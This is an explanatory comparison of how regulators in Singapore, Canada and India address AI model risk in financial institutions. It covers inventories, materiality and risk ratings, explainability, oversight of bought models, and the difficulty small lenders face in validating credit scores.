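The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and the supervisor of its banks, insurers and securities firms. In mid-2024 it examined how a group of banks managed the model risk of AI, including generative AI, and in December it published its observations in an information paper. The review covered who oversees AI in each bank, how the bank finds and lists its AI, and how it tests and monitors the models.

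Banks generally judged a model's materiality by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it, meaning how far the output takes effect without a person stepping in. Suppose two banks use the same language model to summarise loan files, but officers at one bank also read the files and officers at the other read only the summaries. Impact and complexity are the same, so only a rating that includes reliance would differ between the two banks.

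The banks reserved independent validation mainly for the more material models and let the developers' colleagues review others. They used generative AI mostly to help staff, not to deal directly with customers, which matches what the Basel Committee had heard. Some banks could not inspect the AI they got from outside firms, so they ran it on varied data to look for instability and bias, which the MAS called compensatory testing. The MAS presented all this as good practice and imposed no new requirement.

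On 13 November 2025, the MAS proposed guidelines based on the review and its discussions with firms, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* lists the draft's four parts as oversight, risk management systems, controls over the life cycle of each AI use, and firms' capability. In its response to the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, strongly supported the guidelines' aims.

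The MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says they expressly include generative AI and AI agents.

Singapore's regulator set two deadlines. Financial firms should have their oversight and risk management systems in place by 7 October 2027, the date that Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) gave as the deadline. The expectations on life cycle controls and capability follow on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft had given firms twelve months for everything, so they gained an extra year for the second, more expensive part.

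The order makes sense, because a bank cannot match its controls to materiality before it has found and rated its AI. But a bank could finish its ratings in October 2027, learn that a lending model is among its most material, and still have twelve months before the MAS expects the matching controls. Banks that already test such models have little reason to stop, but a bank that had never tested them would be under little pressure from the guidelines to start quickly.

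The draft made the board and senior management responsible for identifying AI, assessing its materiality and keeping an inventory of it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. An inventory limited to AI requires a firm to decide what counts as AI. A bank could reasonably include a random forest but leave out a three-variable loan formula that does the same job.

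Under new guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), firms are accountable for the AI in their services even if another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The draft guidelines listed explainability among the life cycle controls, along with fairness, human oversight and testing. Rahmat Lim & Partners note that firms were to apply each control where it was relevant and in proportion to the materiality of the use. A credit model would therefore need a good explanation, while a language model that drafts invitations might need none, and the firm decides how much each use requires.

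Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but the MAS can count it against a firm when it assesses the firm's risks. The MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on AI agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

### Canada

Canada has no separate text on AI for banks. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies at the federal level, added AI to its general guideline on model risk, E-23. The revised guideline was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It replaces a 2017 version that covered only deposit-taking institutions and expected less of those that did not use their own models to calculate capital.

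OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. The assumptions can be theoretical, empirical or based on judgment, so a scorecard that an experienced lender wrote from memory can count as a model. A model has one component for inputs, one that processes them by identifying relationships between them, and one that presents the results in a form staff can use.

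E-23's definition of a model refers to "results", whereas the American definition of 2011 required quantitative estimates. A summary of a loan file is plainly a result, so OSFI did not need a special provision to cover generative AI in E-23. A Canadian bank also gains nothing by arguing that its software is not AI, because E-23 covers models whether or not they use AI.

The inventory covers models whose inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, is more than negligible. For each model, a bank records details such as its owner, origin, approved uses, limitations and risk rating. The bank has to roughly judge a model's risk before deciding whether to list it, so a model whose risk is wrongly judged negligible escapes the checks that would have caught the mistake.

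The bank rates a model's risk using quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers, and qualitative ones, such as the model's purpose, complexity and autonomy, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. The rating determines how thoroughly and how often the bank reviews the model and who has to approve it.

Growth is an unusual but useful factor in rating models. If a bank launches an automated loan product with C$50 million of lending and the portfolio triples every year, it reaches C$450 million after two years. If the bank rated the model as minor because the portfolio was small at launch, and scheduled the next review for the end of the second year, the portfolio would be nine times as large by then. A rating that accounts for growth would bring the review forward.

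Under OSFI's Guideline E-23, how explainable a model needs to be depends on what the bank uses it for and how risky it is, which is close to the Basel Committee's view. Models a bank buys fall under the same framework as those it builds, so the bank has to satisfy itself that a supplier's model is sound, and do more work for models with a higher risk rating. OSFI's guidelines are not legislation, but its supervisors assess institutions against them.

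### India

The Reserve Bank of India published its final guidance on model risk on 3 December 2026. It had consulted on a draft, with comments due by 24 July (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). The final text covers commercial banks, including foreign ones, as well as small finance banks, payments banks, co-operative banks, non-bank lenders of every size and credit information companies, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. This scope, which includes even rural co-operative banks, is the widest of any model-risk guidance described so far.

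The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) is largely advisory. It uses "should" almost throughout, and its stated purpose is to help lenders strengthen their own frameworks. If it conflicts with one of the Reserve Bank's Directions, which bind lenders, the Directions prevail. The Reserve Bank's earlier draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, used "shall" and covered only credit models, so the Reserve Bank widened the scope and softened the wording between 2024 and 2026.

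EconoTimes' account of the final text gives no start date. It reports that further requirements for AI may follow, also without a timetable.

#### What counts as a model

The draft definition covers decision-based rules and other tools that materially affect decisions, whether or not the lender calls them models. The Reserve Bank gave the example of a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices. It is only a tool when it does simple arithmetic, but it becomes a model once a lender uses it to set the interest rate a borrower pays. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI, 2026) concluded that lenders cannot exempt old tools just because nobody thinks of them as AI. The American guidance of April 2026 excludes such tools.

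The definition includes generative AI, which the draft mentions by name. Under the draft, lenders should limit hallucinations through system-wide controls or the design of the model, particularly where the output reaches customers or influences decisions. Customers should be told when they are talking to a chatbot and be able to switch to a person on request.

The inventory lists models in use, in development and retired. No one in the firm should use a model that is not on it. Each entry names the model's owner, developer, validator and approver, and records its risk tier, its intended use and the other models that feed into it or depend on it. A validator who looks up a random forest can see, for example, that a language model supplies one of its inputs. Retired models stay on the list for at least ten years, which helps if a borrower complains years later about a loan that the firm refused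 using one of them.

#### Ratings that do not average out

The Basel Committee had left open how a bank should weigh a simple formula that sets interest rates for a million customers against a complex language model that drafts minutes. The Reserve Bank of India partly answered this when it said lenders should not let one factor dilute another, so low complexity should not greatly lower the rating of a highly material model.

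If a lender scored materiality and complexity from 1 to 5 and averaged them, the interest-rate formula (5 for materiality, 1 for complexity) and the minute-taker (1 and 5) would both get a 3. Under the draft, the formula should stay near the top. The draft is less clear about the minute-taker, since a lender could argue that averaging should not hide high complexity either.

Models in a high tier need approval from the board's risk management committee, a requirement that the final text keeps. The lender should review every tier at least once a year.

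#### Explanation and harm

A lender should set an explainability threshold for each AI model, with higher thresholds for models that drive material decisions or strongly affect customers. If it cannot fully explain a model, it should add controls, such as validating the model more often, limiting its use and corroborating its outputs before anyone relies on them.

An officer can check a summary against the loan file, but a default estimate is harder to corroborate because the borrower has not yet had the chance to repay.

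Like the other bodies, the Reserve Bank chose no number for these thresholds. It was blunter on consumer protection, writing in the draft that a regulated entity "should not use any model that harms consumer." Taken literally, this would rule out every credit model, since all of them refuse some people who would have repaid. The Reserve Bank presumably meant unfair or avoidable harm, but did not say so.

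On human oversight, the draft states that lenders should periodically review overrides, incidents and near misses. They should also allow for decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to approve whatever the machine suggests. EconoTimes reports that the final text covers both, as well as the power to override, suspend or switch off a system.

### How much the three texts owe to Basel and the FSB

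None of the three supervisors needed the 2024 reports to get started. OSFI published a draft of the new E-23 for comment in November 2023, six months before the Basel Committee's report. The MAS was already examining banks while the FSB was still writing its report. The MAS published its draft guidelines seven months before the FSB's sound practices, and the final version eight days before them. Ho Hern Shin of the MAS led the FSB's work on AI, so the MAS probably influenced the FSB at least as much as the FSB influenced the MAS.

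India's draft guidance on model risk appeared in the same month as the FSB's draft and cites neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee. EconoTimes reports that the Reserve Bank of India pointed instead to its own 2024 draft and to the 2025 report of its FREE-AI Committee on AI in finance. The Reserve Bank's *Draft Guidance on Regulatory Expectations for Data Governance* does cite the Basel Committee's older principles on risk data.

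The Reserve Bank's wording suggests another source, as two passages are very close to OSFI's. One defines a model by its inputs, processing and outputs, with "theoretical, empirical, or judgement-based assumptions". The other lists model errors, from inappropriate specification to flawed hypotheses and incomplete data. The three-part definition goes back to American guidance of 2011. National supervisors seem to have learned how to write about model risk mainly from one another.

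The international reports matter more on subjects that the national texts cover only briefly. The Indian draft asks lenders to consider their dependence on a few AI providers, and changes in a model's behaviour after the provider updates it. The first of these is the FSB's concern about concentration, applied to a single firm.

### Can a small lender validate a model it cannot see into?

In the draft, the Reserve Bank of India wanted validators to assess a model's inputs (including the data behind it), the soundness of its design, its performance, and whether it suits the intended use. A small co-operative bank that buys its credit score from a software company might have only a list of the inputs and a short brochure for this assessment.

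The bank can do some of this without help. It can run a few hundred invented applications through the scoring model, changing one input at a time, which would expose a fault such as too many points for forty years in one job. It can also check whether its own borrowers resemble the customers the supplier says the score is for.

A small lender has trouble checking a credit score's performance because it has few defaults to learn from. Suppose a bank has 600 loans and its score predicts a default rate of 5 per cent, or 30 defaults a year, when the true rate is 6.5 per cent, or about 39. If the bank sets its alarm at 40 or more defaults, an accurate score would trigger it by chance about once in 25 years, but the faulty score would go undetected in any given year more than half the time. A lender with 6,000 loans and the same tolerance for false alarms would almost certainly detect the fault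 in the first year. Both calculations assume that borrowers default independently, and the small bank's chances of detecting the fault are worse if they do not.

The co-operative bank cannot see the data and design behind the score unless the supplier discloses them. It can therefore check, to a limited extent, how the score behaves, but it cannot validate the score in the full sense the Reserve Bank described.

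Staffing is also a problem. All About Fintech's *RBI's draft model risk management guidance*, a newsletter, points out that every model now needs an owner, a developer, a validator and an approver, and that an independent validator is a structural cost for a lender with a small team. If the lender also buys loan software that contains a language model, a proper test of its summaries can take 100 hours of marking. That would occupy three credit officers for almost a week each, and again after every update.

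India's approach to bought models is the strictest on paper. Both the draft and the final text say the lender should validate a bought model itself, even if the supplier provides a certificate. The draft also says the contract should secure audit rights for the lender and its supervisor, and enough technical documentation to validate the model. The board's risk committee should give every bought model extra attention, whatever its tier. At a small bank that buys nearly all its models, this would give the committee little basis for setting priorities.

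A bank that makes 600 loans a year lacks the bargaining power to get such a contract. The Reserve Bank evidently knew this, because another paragraph of the draft covers suppliers that disclose too little. Under that paragraph, the lender should identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for instance by limiting how it uses the model. A strict examiner could apply the contract paragraph and tell the co-operative bank not to sign, while a lenient one could apply the other and accept the score with a cap on loan size. Since both paragraphs use "should", the lenient reading is more likely to prevail.

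Limiting how the bank uses the score is a decent answer if the limits are real. The bank could use the score to sort applications into a fast queue and a slow one, with an officer deciding every application. It would then lose little if the score were wrong, but it would also gain less from buying it.

Singapore's draft dealt with the problem by lowering the requirements for some firms. Firms that do not use AI in an integrated way would need only basic policies, and branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups could use the parent's framework, according to Mondaq. The second concession helps the Singapore branch of a large bank, which has validators at head office, but not an independent local lender. That lender can use free material instead. In March 2026 the MAS published a toolkit developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, and four days later the Association of Banks in Singapore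 issued a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, as described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026). A small firm can learn from these how to rate and test a model, but they give it no way to make the supplier share information.

Canada's Guideline E-23 scales model reviews to the size of the institution and the risk of the model. A small institution can do a modest review of a model with a low risk rating, but a credit score that decides most of its lending will not have a low rating. Provincial authorities, not OSFI, supervise most Canadian credit unions, so the lenders with the fewest validators are often outside E-23.

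India's draft guidance also covers credit information companies, which collect borrowers' records and sell scores based on them. Singapore and Canada do not seem to have used this approach. These companies should validate and document their own models, under the same supervisor as the lenders that buy their scores. Lenders still have to do their own validation, and the draft does not oblige the companies to show them the documentation. But the Reserve Bank can ask for it and judge the data and the design, which the co-operative bank could not do. The guidance does not cover the software company in the example.

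Small lenders could also pool their default records. Ten co-operative banks that use the same score together make 6,000 loans a year, enough to expose the fault that each would probably miss alone. Each bank would still need to check that its own borrowers resemble the others', and the comparison fails if the supplier has given some banks a different version of the score without telling them.
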